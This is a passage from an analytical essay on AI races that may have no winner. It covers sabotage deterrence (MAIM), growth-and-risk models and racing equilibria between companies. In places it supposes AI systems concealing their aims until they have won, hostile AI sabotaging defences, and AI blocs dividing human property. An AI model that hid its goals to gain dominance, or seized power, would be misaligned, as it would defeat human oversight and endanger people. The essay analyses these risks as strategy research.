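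If a singleton would be bad, Millidge's argument implies that the runners-up also have a reason to keep racing. A company with no hope of coming first can still stay close behind, so that the leader has less time to turn its lead into dominance. People who want to prevent anyone from winning may therefore help keep the race going.

### Competition that goes on selecting values

A long stalemate would give competition time to change the competitors' values. Rivalry among families, firms and states has helped shape what people value today, but many forecasters assume that advanced AI will end this process. In their scenarios, either a single system fixes its goals and rules for ever, or each of many systems learns to build successors that share its values exactly. In the second case, the initial mix of values would last.

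Exact copying is slower, however, because an AI that insists on proving that its successor shares its aims will advance more slowly than one that accepts any powerful descendant. Suppose the two kinds start out equal, and the careful kind grows by 18% a year and the careless kind by 20%. After a century the careful systems have about 16% of the total, and after three centuries less than 1%. They could act like the careless ones until they have won and then return to their own purposes, but those purposes would have to survive every redesign in between. Complete carelessness also fails, since a system whose descendants don't resemble it at all has passed nothing on. The likely result is imperfect copying, with values that drift but remain partly recognisable. Even under a singleton, some of this selection could continue among its parts.

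Rivals who understand this selection could agree to stop it. If the careful and careless systems split all resources equally and kept to the split, the careless ones would gain nothing by growing faster, and selection would weaken. Millidge thinks the obvious way out of a stalemate is for the AI systems to share the universe in proportion to their strength, which is close to the settlement *Freeing Thucydides* predicts. But their successors would have to honour a treaty they did not sign, and their willingness to do so could drift like any other value. The deal will only slow selection down unless something enforces it after the signatories are gone.

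### Deterrence by sabotage

In Millidge's stalemate, nobody is strong enough to win. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a stalemate in which a country might be strong enough, but its rivals would wreck the attempt. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then the head of the data company Scale AI.

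Nuclear deterrence relies on the victim's ability to hit back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which works with the same "suicide region" as Tan's model, puts this in a formula. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D the damage to the attacker if it doesn't, and I the cost of mounting the attack. Striking first is worthwhile only if the prize is greater than

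(I + (1 − π)D) / π

If D is 1,000 and I is 10, a strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds about 122 when the chance of success is 90%, or 9,100 when it is 10%. Hidden submarines keep the chance of success close to zero, so no realistic prize is large enough. In the paper's model, nothing comparable restrains a race to AGI because the loser cannot strike back, so a deterrent would have to work before the winner reached AGI.

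In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain how sabotage could keep the race from producing a winner. Like Katzke and Futerman, they think rivals would fear for their nuclear deterrents. Even America's allies would have to worry that the builders might lose control of their AI. Other states would therefore rather stop the project than let it succeed.

For now, states can probably stop a rival's project to build superintelligence. The project needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could cut off the supply of the best chips for months or years. Rivals would start with cyberattacks and covert sabotage, then escalate towards missile strikes if the project continued. A government that foresees this holds back, and since its rivals face the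 same threat, nobody builds superintelligence alone.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that some version of this may be the default. It would be stable only if each side could monitor and sabotage the other's work well enough, though governments could deliberately strengthen both abilities.

Rivals may find it difficult to see enough of each other's progress. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that the scheme assumes they can detect a certain level of progress in time to interrupt it. Hendrycks and his co-authors would watch for an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. Abecassis objects that this could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years. Delaney notes in *Crucial considerations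 in ASI deterrence* that if progress is slow enough, the laggards keep up without attacking anyone. Sabotage therefore matters only if progress is fast enough for the leader to get away but slow enough for its rivals to react first.

The rivals would also need to know when to act. Wildeford and Delaney object in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack crosses a clear line, and AI development has no equivalent. The leader could add computing power gradually, so that no single step seemed worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can work too. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying exactly where the line is, and nobody has brought down the American power grid. The weakness in this comparison is that everyone would know about a blackout by the next morning. A laboratory could go from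 automating 40% of its research to 50% and then 60% without a rival government ever being able to persuade its generals that it was time to act.

Defences could improve as well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fortifying a project takes so much time and money that it would slow the research, and that it would reveal the builders' intentions. This is a good answer over a few years, but over several decades a rich country could spread its training across many sites or build large facilities underground.

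Delaney's suggestions for people who favour deterrence include having a country build its data centres in remote places, so that an enemy could destroy them with less loss of life, and stop short of the strongest cybersecurity. The superpowers similarly agreed in a 1972 treaty to stay mostly undefended against each other's missiles. The treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew.

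Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A country that stops its project loses roughly what it would lose if its rivals sabotaged it, so it may as well carry on. They also fear that a government with poor intelligence would attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence creates the danger of a premature attack, with or without a doctrine of sabotage. They answer the first objection by arguing that threats can still push a determined country towards less risky methods and make it spend money on protection. They don't believe a country would go on at all costs if it expected its rivals to keep escalating. That seems right, but the extra deterrence comes from the prospect of a wider war. Rendall and colleagues add that secret cyberattacks could lead a government into a confrontation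 when it doesn't know that its own systems are already compromised.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare their scheme to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Those efforts included computer sabotage around 2010 and bombing in 2025, which suggests that sabotage can delay a project for years and still need repeating. But Iran could not do the same to American laboratories, so we can learn little from this case about what happens when both sides can sabotage each other.

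Delaney puts the chance that sabotage or the threat of it delays American AI by at least six months at about 25%. He multiplies a 70% chance that China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that China then acts, and a 60% chance that the United States backs down. Whether the standoff could then last for years or decades depends, in his view, on each side being able to verify what the other is doing. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves hope only that it will hold "for some years", until states can move to something more stable. Deterrence by sabotage is therefore better evidence that the race could go on for a decade without a winner than that it could go on forever without one.

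### Safety as a permanent job

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, thinks his colleagues are wrong to plan for an ending. They constantly ask each other "What are your timelines?", as though humanity will have succeeded or failed by some date. He reasons that if AI transforms the world and humanity survives, either a coalition will monopolise the technology or it will spread. He considers a monopoly unlikely because no country used its nuclear weapons to take over the world in the 1940s, and transformative technologies have consistently spread.

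Once powerful AI has spread, some of the people who run it will be reckless or malicious, and an AI that faithfully does what they want won't protect against them. Nuclear bombs and power stations nearly always do what their owners intend, but the world is still in danger of nuclear war because of its institutions. Casper therefore wants people who work on AI safety to help governments oversee AI, make developers more open and prepare for disasters. He expects this to be a "neverending, unsexy struggle".

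Steven Byrnes, who works on making AI share human aims, replied that the spread of AI makes that technical problem more pressing. If nobody solves it, he argued, more and more people will learn how to build powerful systems that don't care whether humans live, and will make money by running them. Another commenter thought the whole challenge would last "a few decades at most", because systems much smarter than people would be able to solve most coordination problems.

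That second reply assumes that rivals fail to cooperate because they aren't clever enough. But giving each side a brilliant adviser would not solve Powell's problem of unenforceable promises unless both sides trusted the same adviser to enforce the bargain. Casper's institutions might therefore be needed for much longer than a few decades, though a trusted enforcer would make many of them obsolete.

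The blogger Scott Alexander has similarly argued that most technologies aren't races. Germany had the first practical petrol car in the 1880s, the United States made most of the world's cars by the 1920s, and China makes the most today. No country won a race for the car, and those that came to it late could still build roads. Millidge thinks Alexander is right if many AI systems improve gradually side by side, since a company a few months behind then loses only some customers, but very wrong if the first system to pull ahead can take over. Nobody yet knows which will happen, and a government that only suspects the race can be won may compete as hard as one that is sure of it.

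### A stable balance can be a dangerous one

An endless war between two blocs of AI systems would count as stable, because neither bloc could win. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft essay on worlds with one or many superintelligences, warns that such systems might wage long and fruitless wars in which humanity is a "civilian casualty", even if many of the systems were on humanity's side.

Having many AI systems brings some safety. People could learn from a badly designed first system and do better with the second, whereas the designers of a singleton get one attempt. Humans might also keep some influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. Millidge points out that societies live with criminals, so a minority of hostile AI systems need not be fatal unless attacking is much easier than defending, in which case one could be enough. He also worries that competition would put friendly systems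 at a disadvantage, because an AI that devotes part of its effort to helping humans will expand more slowly than one that devotes none.

A balance of power can be dangerous for its weaker members, as Europe's was for Poland. In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria each annexed part of Poland, partly so that none of them would gain too much over the others. By 1795 Poland no longer existed, and the three powers were still roughly in balance. Evenly matched AI systems could similarly agree to divide whatever humans still own.

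## Why the danger could pass while rivalry continues

A balance that nobody can upset would be much easier to live with if it became safer every decade. This could happen without a winner or a treaty, because people invent protections and become willing to pay for them.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner have developed this argument in several versions of *Existential Risk and Growth*, the latest from December 2025. If a dangerous technology already exists, standing still is dangerous too, whereas earlier economists usually assumed it was perfectly safe. Further progress can reduce that danger by bringing technical solutions sooner and by making people rich enough to want more safety.

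### Passing through dangerous levels faster

In the simplest model, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner set out in the December 2024 version of their paper, all the danger is state risk, meaning that the hazard rate δ depends only on the level of technology, A. At a given level, people may know how to engineer viruses and also how to detect them and vaccinate against them, and δ(A) is the net danger. Technology always advances in this model, so the world passes through each level exactly once.

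This makes it possible to add up cumulative risk over levels of technology instead of over years:

X = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

The second integral multiplies the danger at each level by the time spent there, which is one divided by the speed of progress. Because speed appears only in the denominator, going faster through any range of levels reduces X, as long as X was finite to begin with.

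Suppose the world has to get through three levels before it is safe. The hazard rate is 0.1% a year at the first, 1% at the second and 0.1% at the third. If each level takes 50 years, cumulative risk is 0.6 and the chance of getting through is 55%. If the world moves twice as fast, cumulative risk is 0.3 and the chance is 74%. If it moves at the original speed but halts for an extra century at the second level, cumulative risk is 1.6 and the chance is 20%.

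In this model, people at the first level would be mistaken to oppose going faster because it would bring the tenfold rise in danger forward by 25 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider a shock that returns the world to the technology of 1924. This might make the world safer for a while, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

Nothing in the model implies that a safe level exists. If δ never falls far enough, X is infinite, catastrophe is certain, and a temporary burst of speed makes no difference. A permanent change of speed can sometimes alter the outcome. For example, if the hazard rate is proportional to 1/A, surviving forever is impossible when A grows in proportion to time but possible when A grows with the square of time.

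The result also requires everything that affects the danger to speed up together, and an AI race speeds up AI much more than treaties or inspections. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard rate is the level of technology, A, multiplied by a safety factor that falls as 1/(1 + t)² however fast A grows. Cumulative risk is finite if A grows as (1 + t)^0.5 but infinite if A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, so the faster growth reduces the chance of lasting survival to zero.

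AI may be like this example. A reader commenting on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the 2019 post that presented Aschenbrenner's first draft, cites two arguments. Wei Dai argued that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and gets less effort, so slower growth would give work on safe AI more time to catch up. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people than work on safe AI, and gains more from extra computing power. If they are right, general economic growth helps the dangerous work more than the safety work.

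### Becoming rich enough to pay for safety

The second mechanism can make the world safer even if every new technology is more dangerous than the last. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a planner who decides what share x of the world's potential consumption people actually get to consume. They give up the rest for safety, by spending it on protection or by banning profitable but risky technologies. The hazard rate is

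δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β

where δ̄ is a constant, A is now the most that people could consume, α measures how quickly technology adds danger and β how strongly sacrifices reduce it. The model assumes that β is greater than α. This means that if people kept their consumption fixed and put all further growth into safety, the danger would fall. If β were smaller, catastrophe would be unavoidable unless consumption shrank to nothing.

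The planner's choice depends mostly on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When γ is 1, doubling your consumption is worth the same to you however rich you are, but when it is above 1, each doubling is worth less than the one before.

At first people are poor and value extra consumption highly, so the planner gives up none of it for safety, and the hazard rate rises as technology advances. Eventually the reduction in danger from giving up 1% of consumption is worth more than the consumption itself, and from then on the planner sacrifices more and more for safety. With γ above 1, the benefit of another 1% of consumption shrinks towards zero while the value of the future approaches a fixed ceiling. To keep the two in balance, the planner drives the hazard rate towards zero too, at a steady percentage a year, so the total hazard over all time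 stays finite. The hazard rate therefore rises and then falls as people get richer, a pattern that economists call a *Kuznets curve* and have also used to describe pollution.

If γ is exactly 1, the hazard rate still falls, but only in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow for anyone to survive forever. If γ is below 1, the hazard rate settles at a constant level.

The paper's simulation sets γ at 1.5, growth at 2% a year and today's hazard rate at about 0.1% a year. In this simulation, the hazard rate peaks about 25 years from now, and the chance of surviving forever is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

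After the peak, the hazard rate falls by only 0.4% a year in the long run, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. More than nine-tenths of the remaining cumulative risk comes after the peak, when people can already see the danger falling. At the same long-run rates, people living a century after the peak would give up about 70% of what they could consume. They would still be richer than their ancestors, since consumption grows by 0.8% a year, but they would have to accept restrictions far beyond anything governments now impose on AI.

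All these numbers depend on an untested equation. *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 2*, a critique of an earlier version of the model, calls its hazard equation a vast simplification with little empirical evidence behind it. In that version, long-run survival depends on two constants in the equation, even if everyone coordinates perfectly and cares about the future as much as the present. The newer version has the same weakness. We don't know whether spending ten times as much on AI safety would make systems much safer or only slightly safer, which we would need to know to apply the model to AI.

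### When going faster adds danger

The analysis so far applies when the danger comes from having a technology. If it comes from inventing one, the effect of speed depends on how steeply the hazard rate rises with it. Suppose the hazard rate is proportional to the speed of progress raised to some power ζ. Going twice as fast through a given range of technology takes half the time. If ζ is 1, the hazard rate doubles for half as long, so the total risk is unchanged. If ζ is 2, the hazard rate quadruples for half as long, so the total risk doubles. If ζ is below 1, going faster still reduces the total risk.

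Both kinds of risk probably exist at once, so there is a speed of progress that minimizes their total. Suppose that at today's speed each new level of technology brings 0.4% of state risk and 0.1% of transition risk, and that ζ is 2. At double the speed, both risks are 0.2%, so the total falls from 0.5% to 0.4%. At four times today's speed, state risk is 0.1% and transition risk is 0.4%, so the total is 0.5% again.

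Trammell and Aschenbrenner make this point in the latest version of their paper, in a passage quoted by 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter. If risk rises steeply enough with speed, the safest growth rate may be finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. They add that the safest rate "may easily be high". 2PM goes much further and tells executives that "speed is the only instrument that compresses exposure". This can't be right if there is a safest speed, because people might already be going faster than that. A company that trains its next model before it has understood the last one could easily be doing so.

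The planner's response makes speed less dangerous in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model of transition risk. Once safety spending is under way, a brief acceleration raises cumulative risk only if ζ exceeds 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the simulation's numbers. But this result depends on one safety effort covering many experiments at once. Monitoring a city's sewage for new diseases covers every laboratory there, whereas each laboratory needs its own safety equipment. Much AI safety work seems closer to the equipment, since developers have to test each new model separately. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe this part of their paper as "in no sense a thorough study".

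A pause may also do more good than the simplest model implies. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) separates state risk from transition risk. Slowing down spreads the same advances over more months, which adds state risk and leaves transition risk unchanged. But it gives safety researchers more time, and what they learn protects against every later model. Gan's scenario runs from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe.

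Gan then supposes that a company spends up to a year putting all its computing power into safety research before it starts. Because computing power keeps growing, after a year's delay the company needs only an eighth of its total for research that would have taken half at the start. It can therefore follow the original timetable and leave much of the rest for safety. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, even if safety research is only just productive enough to keep the plan within the scenario's limits on danger and delay. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Still, the scenario shows how using a halt for safety research could remove most of the risk, even though a halt spent merely waiting adds to it.

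### What competition does to the result

The planner in these models decides for the whole world, and some of the harm from removing the planner is easy to calculate. Suppose two equal countries each cause half the danger and care only about their own people. When one gives up consumption for safety, it protects both populations but considers only the benefit to its own, so it gives up too little. In the model, this is equivalent to halving the value of the future. With the simulation's numbers, the hazard rate ends up about 1.7 times as high as under the planner, or 6.3 times as high with ten such countries. But it still falls at the same percentage rate, so ordinary selfishness makes the dangerous period worse without making it permanent.

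A race gives countries a further reason to take risks. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a draft paper, models two teams that each choose how much AI to use. Each unit of AI raises consumption by about 10% and adds 0.01 to cumulative risk. The team with more AI, including any head start, wins, and the loser gets only a fraction of the winner's consumption. The leader has to use enough AI that its rival would rather lose than overtake it.

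A planner would use 40 units and accept a 67% chance of survival. If the loser gets 70% of what the winner gets and the leader starts 1.8 units ahead, the leader uses about 140 units and the chance of survival falls to 25%. In that case, both teams would have been better off with no AI. With a head start of 3.6 units, the leader could safely choose the planner's 40.

The wealth effect still applies in this race. As both teams get richer, they care less about winning more consumption and more about staying alive, so they eventually stop racing. Currie's formula implies that if the same teams held a second race with the same head start, they would already be rich enough to have almost no reason to run it. The model covers a single race with a winner, so it can't be used to predict how an endless rivalry would go, but it suggests that rivals competing for wealth might lose interest in racing.

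But they would have to survive the first race, and their chance of doing so depends heavily on how badly the winner treats the loser. If the loser gets half of the winner's consumption instead of 70%, the chance of survival drops from 25% to about 4%. Currie defends the 70% assumption by pointing to Japan, whose income per person had reached about 77% of America's by 1980. But the United States wanted Japan as an ally against the Soviet Union. A government that expects worse treatment will race further, and Currie admits it is hard to imagine China giving up because the Americans promise enough growth for everyone.

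Rivals may also care about more than wealth. One commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* doubted the draft's assumption that the world allocates its resources optimally, and worried that competition between states could change the results. Fear of conquest could have this effect. People who have enough to eat may well lose interest in competing for more, but they will still want to avoid conquest, and may fear it more because they have more to lose. Wealth then increases spending on both safety and dangerous weapons, and it's unclear from the model which will grow faster.

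### Shulman's seven reasons

Carl Shulman is fairly optimistic about the long run. In the comment that the EA Forum reproduces, he gives seven reasons for expecting the rate of catastrophe to approach zero. Most of them concern dangers in general, and only two are directly about AI. Some would work among rivals, while others require somebody with authority over them:

| Reason | Does it need authority over the rivals? |
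|---|---|
| Wealth and technology protect people from natural disasters | No |
| Cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation stop biological threats | No, if each country can protect itself |
| Neutral countries can withstand a nuclear winter | No |
| Local production lets industry regrow after a disruption | No |
| Space colonies survive disasters elsewhere | No |
| Aligned AI, which does what people intend, blocks misaligned AI | Only if it must act inside a rival's territory |
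| Stable policies last, such as a ban on war with weapons of mass destruction that AI police enforce for billions of years | Yes |

The protections in the first five reasons could make almost any catastrophe easier to survive. A country with its own food, factories and air filters doesn't need to trust its neighbours. Several of these protections would also help against a hostile AI, since it might use a virus or a nuclear war to kill people. But a hostile AI, unlike an asteroid, could adapt to them, for example by sabotaging the filters or following the colonists into space.

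The sixth reason is therefore the most important for an AI race without a winner. If aligned systems can defend the people who own them, each country can protect itself and tolerate reckless neighbours. But if those systems have to shut down a dangerous project in another country before it succeeds, they need either that country's permission or the power to overrule it. Safety would then depend on a kind of authority that a continuing rivalry lacks.

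The seventh reason describes something close to a singleton, at least for war. Anyone who expects the rivalry to continue therefore can't rely on it, which considerably weakens the case that the rate approaches zero.

### Attack and defence

Each country's ability to protect itself depends on whether AI makes attacking or defending easier. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, has argued that it helps defenders. There are good reasons to hope he is right about computer security. Developers can use AI to search a program for flaws before anyone else sees it, so an attacker has to find one that their AI missed. A single repair can also protect every user. As AI becomes better at writing secure programs and proving that they work, some kinds of attack might disappear.

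Attackers have advantages too, because they need only one flaw and many owners install repairs late or never. New software also keeps adding flaws. Suppose it adds 1,000 serious ones a year, and defenders find and fix half of all flaws, old and new, by the end of each year. The number left at year's end settles at 1,000. If AI lets defenders fix 90%, it settles at about 111. If AI also makes programmers write ten times as much software, with ten times as many flaws, it rises back to about 1,100. Both sides could spend far more than before, and the danger would be roughly the same.

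That kind of steady state would be tolerable for ordinary crime, just as banks lose some money to fraud every year and stay in business. But a steady state is not good enough for attacks that could end civilisation, because a constant yearly risk eventually brings catastrophe. The defenders have to keep improving relative to the attackers for as long as the rivalry lasts.

Defence in the physical world may be harder. A new virus can spread in days, while vaccines take time to manufacture and people have to agree to take them. Cheap air filters and constant testing could change this, as Shulman hopes, but only once they are in place nearly everywhere. The most dangerous years might be those after an AI can first design a virus and before these defences are complete.

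Some defences threaten other countries. A missile shield might make a country's rivals less safe, because a country that no longer fears retaliation can attack. An air filter in Beijing doesn't endanger anyone in Washington. For rivals to become safer together, AI has to improve defences like air filters, which all of them can have at once without threatening each other.

### Fresh dangers

Even a successful defence may protect only against weapons that already exist. By the early 1990s, the Cold War had ended and the nuclear danger seemed to be passing. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000 today. Someone drawing a Kuznets curve of risk in the early 1990s could reasonably have put humanity on the downward slope. Many people who worry about extinction now think AI is a bigger danger than nuclear war.

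AI could bring a series of such phases. People might learn to control systems that match human scientists, but those systems might then invent a kind of weapon that nobody had considered. People might find a defence against it, then build a still more capable AI whose behaviour the old tests don't predict. Danger would rise and fall in each phase. The simplest version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model allows for this because δ(A) can have any number of peaks, although their planner's curve has only one.

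Long-run survival depends on whether the phases become less dangerous. If the first phase adds 0.1 to cumulative risk and each later phase adds half as much as the one before, the total over all phases is 0.2, which gives an 82% chance of surviving forever. If every phase adds 0.1, the chance of survival is 37% after ten phases and almost zero after a hundred. In both cases, people at the end of each phase would see the danger falling.

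Later phases could be milder because institutions learn and general defences, such as spare food supplies or an aligned AI that can recognise new threats, carry over from one phase to the next. But a more advanced technology may have more destructive accidents, and a government that has survived several frightening episodes may become less careful. I don't know of any evidence that settles which effect is stronger. One answer follows from the simulation's assumption that richer people can always buy enough extra safety, but the assumption doesn't specify what they would buy.

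### If growth or discovery runs out

The series could end because nothing is left to discover. Physical laws limit how efficient computers and engines can be, and there may be only so many ways to build an intelligent machine. Running out of discoveries would end transition risk, but as with any permanent freeze, people would still face any state risk from the technologies they already had.

Commenters on Aschenbrenner's draft disagreed about how far the hazard rate would fall if growth stopped. One thought that a thousand-year halt would first bring it close to zero, because nobody would be inventing anything dangerous. Someone replied that if the rate today were 1% a century, a halt might lower it only to 0.8%, because most of the present danger came from things like existing nuclear stockpiles. Another commenter pointed out that safety research could continue after the rest of the economy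 stopped growing. If it did, the hazard rate could keep falling towards zero. So the end of discovery is good news only if the final technologies favour defence, or if people can go on improving their institutions afterwards.

Economic growth is likely to slow even if discovery continues. At 2% a year, wealth would multiply by about 10^86 in 10,000 years, which is about a million times the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner work out how much slowing their planner can tolerate. If potential consumption grows as time raised to the power k, the chance of surviving for ever is positive only when

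k > (β + γ − 1) / ((β − α)(γ − 1))

With the simulation's numbers, k has to be greater than 5, so wealth must grow more than 32-fold every time the elapsed time doubles. That looks too fast for a civilisation whose technology is finished. Settlers who spread through space at a constant speed reach a volume that grows only as the cube of time. If wealth grew in step with that volume, the planner would give up more and more for safety, but not quickly enough. If people lose interest in extra consumption faster, with γ at 3 instead of 1.5, k needs to be only a little above 2, and cubic growth is enough. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard estimates of γ at or below 2 as standard, and at exactly 2 cubic growth is just too slow.

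The formula treats the settlers as a single society that one catastrophe can destroy. If their colonies were far enough apart to survive each other's disasters, as Shulman expects, slower growth might not matter. Rival colonies could also compete for a very long time without any one being able to destroy all the others.

On Earth, the end of discovery would remove one source of rivalry, because the followers could eventually learn everything the leader knew. The AI race, in the sense used here, would be over because nobody could advance AI any further. But the rivals could remain, each with the most powerful weapons anyone will ever build.

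## When racing or restraint sustains itself

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause in AI development if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and ask why companies that would all rather slow down might keep racing.

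In September the same two economists published *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models a race that can in principle go on for ever because nobody ever wins. The model shows when two companies that care only about profit will race and when they will restrain each other without government help.

### Two companies and a moving safety line

Each company in the model chooses a development speed between 0 (a complete pause) and 1 (the fastest possible). It can change its speed at any moment, and its capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety, which covers both alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1, which neither company can increase.

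There is no danger while the more capable company's AI is at or below the level that safety work can handle. Once it exceeds that level, both companies face a chance of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The hazard rate may be constant above that level or rise with the distance from it. A pause doesn't remove the danger at once, because the existing AI stays too capable until safety work catches up. In the terms used earlier, the danger is a state risk.

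Until disaster strikes, a company earns profit at the rate

exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

where α is greater than β and both are positive. A company's own progress raises its profit, its rival's progress lowers it, and equal progress by both makes both richer. Development costs nothing, and there is no finishing line. Each company tries to maximise its expected future profits, discounted at a rate r.

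If both companies race, they advance at speed 1. If they pace, they advance at speed g to keep the leading system exactly level with safety. Fudenberg and Koh first look for equilibria in which each company's speed depends only on the current positions of the two companies and safety.

### Why there are two cutoffs

Suppose both companies are exactly level with safety, and the hazard rate beyond the line is a constant, λ. If both race, their profits grow at the rate α − β. If both pace, profits grow at only g(α − β), but there is no danger. Both companies therefore prefer racing when λ is below

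(1 − g)(α − β)

which is the growth they would give up by pacing. Below this lower cutoff, permanent pacing can't be an equilibrium. Either company could start racing, and it would do at least as well as if both raced, because its rival can't go faster than full speed.

The upper cutoff concerns a company that expects its rival to race no matter what. Suppose this company has a small lead. If it slows to the speed of safety, the danger disappears for as long as the lead lasts. But its rival's progress goes on eating into its profits just as before, so it gives up the full benefit of its own faster development. Slowing down is worthwhile only if λ is above

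(1 − g)α

Below this, the best response to a racing rival is to race, and racing by both is an equilibrium.

Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria. The companies would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about by itself. The gap between the cutoffs is (1 − g)β, so the range in which they can get stuck racing is widest when each company's progress does the most damage to the other's profits. Without that damage, two companies that preferred pacing would pace.

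The same cutoffs apply when the hazard grows with distance from safety, as long as it doesn't grow ever more steeply. Fudenberg and Koh then replace λ with an *effective hazard*, the constant hazard rate that would make racing from the safety line worth the same as it is under the varying hazard.

### Three levels of danger

With α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 and a constant hazard, the lower cutoff is 0.5 and the upper cutoff is 1. The model has no specified unit of time, but a decade gives reasonable numbers. Profits then grow by about 10% a year if both companies race and 5% a year if both pace, and the cutoffs are hazard rates of 5% and 10% a year. This example also uses r = 3, which means discounting future profits by about 30% a year.

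Racing for ever is then worth 1/(2 + λ) per unit of current profit, and pacing for ever is worth 0.4.

| Hazard rate | Value if both race | Value if both pace | What the theorem allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (3% a year) | 0.435 | 0.400 | Racing only |
| 0.7 (7% a year) | 0.370 | 0.400 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 (12% a year) | 0.313 | 0.400 | Pacing only |

A 3% chance of disaster every year is fairly high by ordinary standards, but it isn't enough to make these companies slow down. Companies in a faster-growing industry would tolerate more risk. If racing raised profits by 40% a year and pacing by 20%, they would prefer to race at any hazard rate below 20% a year.

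"Pacing only" is also a weaker result than it sounds. The theorem rules out an equilibrium in which both companies race from every possible position, and it shows that a particular pacing strategy is an equilibrium. Under that strategy, a company that is behind races to catch up, and the leader decides when to wait for it. Once they are level, they pause if they are slightly above safety but race forever if they are far above it.

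They race from there because waiting would mean years of the same danger without any growth. If the chance of disaster is 12% a year, two evenly matched companies will wait for safety only if it can catch up within about 22 months. At 7% a year, they will wait only about eight months. In this example, safety advances half as fast as companies racing at full speed, so companies that race for 22 months from the safety line must then wait another 22 months for safety to catch up. If they race for longer than that, perhaps because they misjudged where the line was, they won't stop even at a 12% yearly chance of disaster.

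### Slowing down alone

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the trap with a leader whose capability, 0.20, equals the level of safety and is slightly above its rival's 0.10. They keep α, β, g and r as above but let the danger rise with distance, which makes the effective hazard 0.9, between the two cutoffs.

If the leader slows to the speed of safety, its rival races and catches up after 0.2 units of time, or two years on the scale used here. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has to start racing again too. The leader gets two safe years but loses its lead. It therefore races from the start, which is worth 0.3448 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3396 for slowing down first.

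If the rival would instead start pacing once it caught up, the same slowdown would be worth about 0.370, and the leader would gain 7% by slowing down rather than lose 1.5%. The leader's choice depends entirely on what it expects its rival to do two years later, and either expectation can come true in the model. Hassabis and Amodei could therefore both sincerely want a slower race and still be right to keep racing.

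### How a smaller danger becomes a certain disaster

If both companies race forever, they get further ahead of safety and the hazard rate never falls, so disaster is eventually certain. At a hazard rate of 3% a year, the chance of lasting a century is 5%. At 12% a year, companies that start at the safety line and pace face no danger, so the companies with the less dangerous technology are the ones certain to meet disaster.

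The racers accept eventual disaster because they discount the future so heavily. With a 3% yearly risk of disaster, half of the expected value of racing arrives in the first three years. They would also race if the risk were 0.1% a year, and disaster would still be certain eventually.

Two kinds of safety progress can therefore have opposite effects. If safety advanced at 0.9 of full speed instead of half, the cutoffs would fall to 1% and 2% a year, and the companies facing a 3% hazard would move from "racing only" to "pacing only". But if safety still advanced at half speed and engineers reduced the hazard from systems beyond the safety line from 12% to 3% a year, pacing would no longer be an equilibrium. Even if safety advances at almost full speed, racing remains an equilibrium when danger rises in proportion to distance and does so gently enough, because the companies then take a long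 time to get into serious danger.

So far the companies have responded only to current positions. If they can also reward or punish past behaviour, they have many more possible arrangements. Fudenberg and Koh prove that companies that start level with safety will still race in every equilibrium if the hazard is below the lower cutoff and

r + λ > (α² + β²)/(α − β)

With α = 2 and β = 1, the right-hand side is 5. At a hazard of 0.3, the discount rate would have to be above 4.7, or 47% a year, which implies extreme impatience. The companies in the example have an r of 3, so they don't meet the condition.

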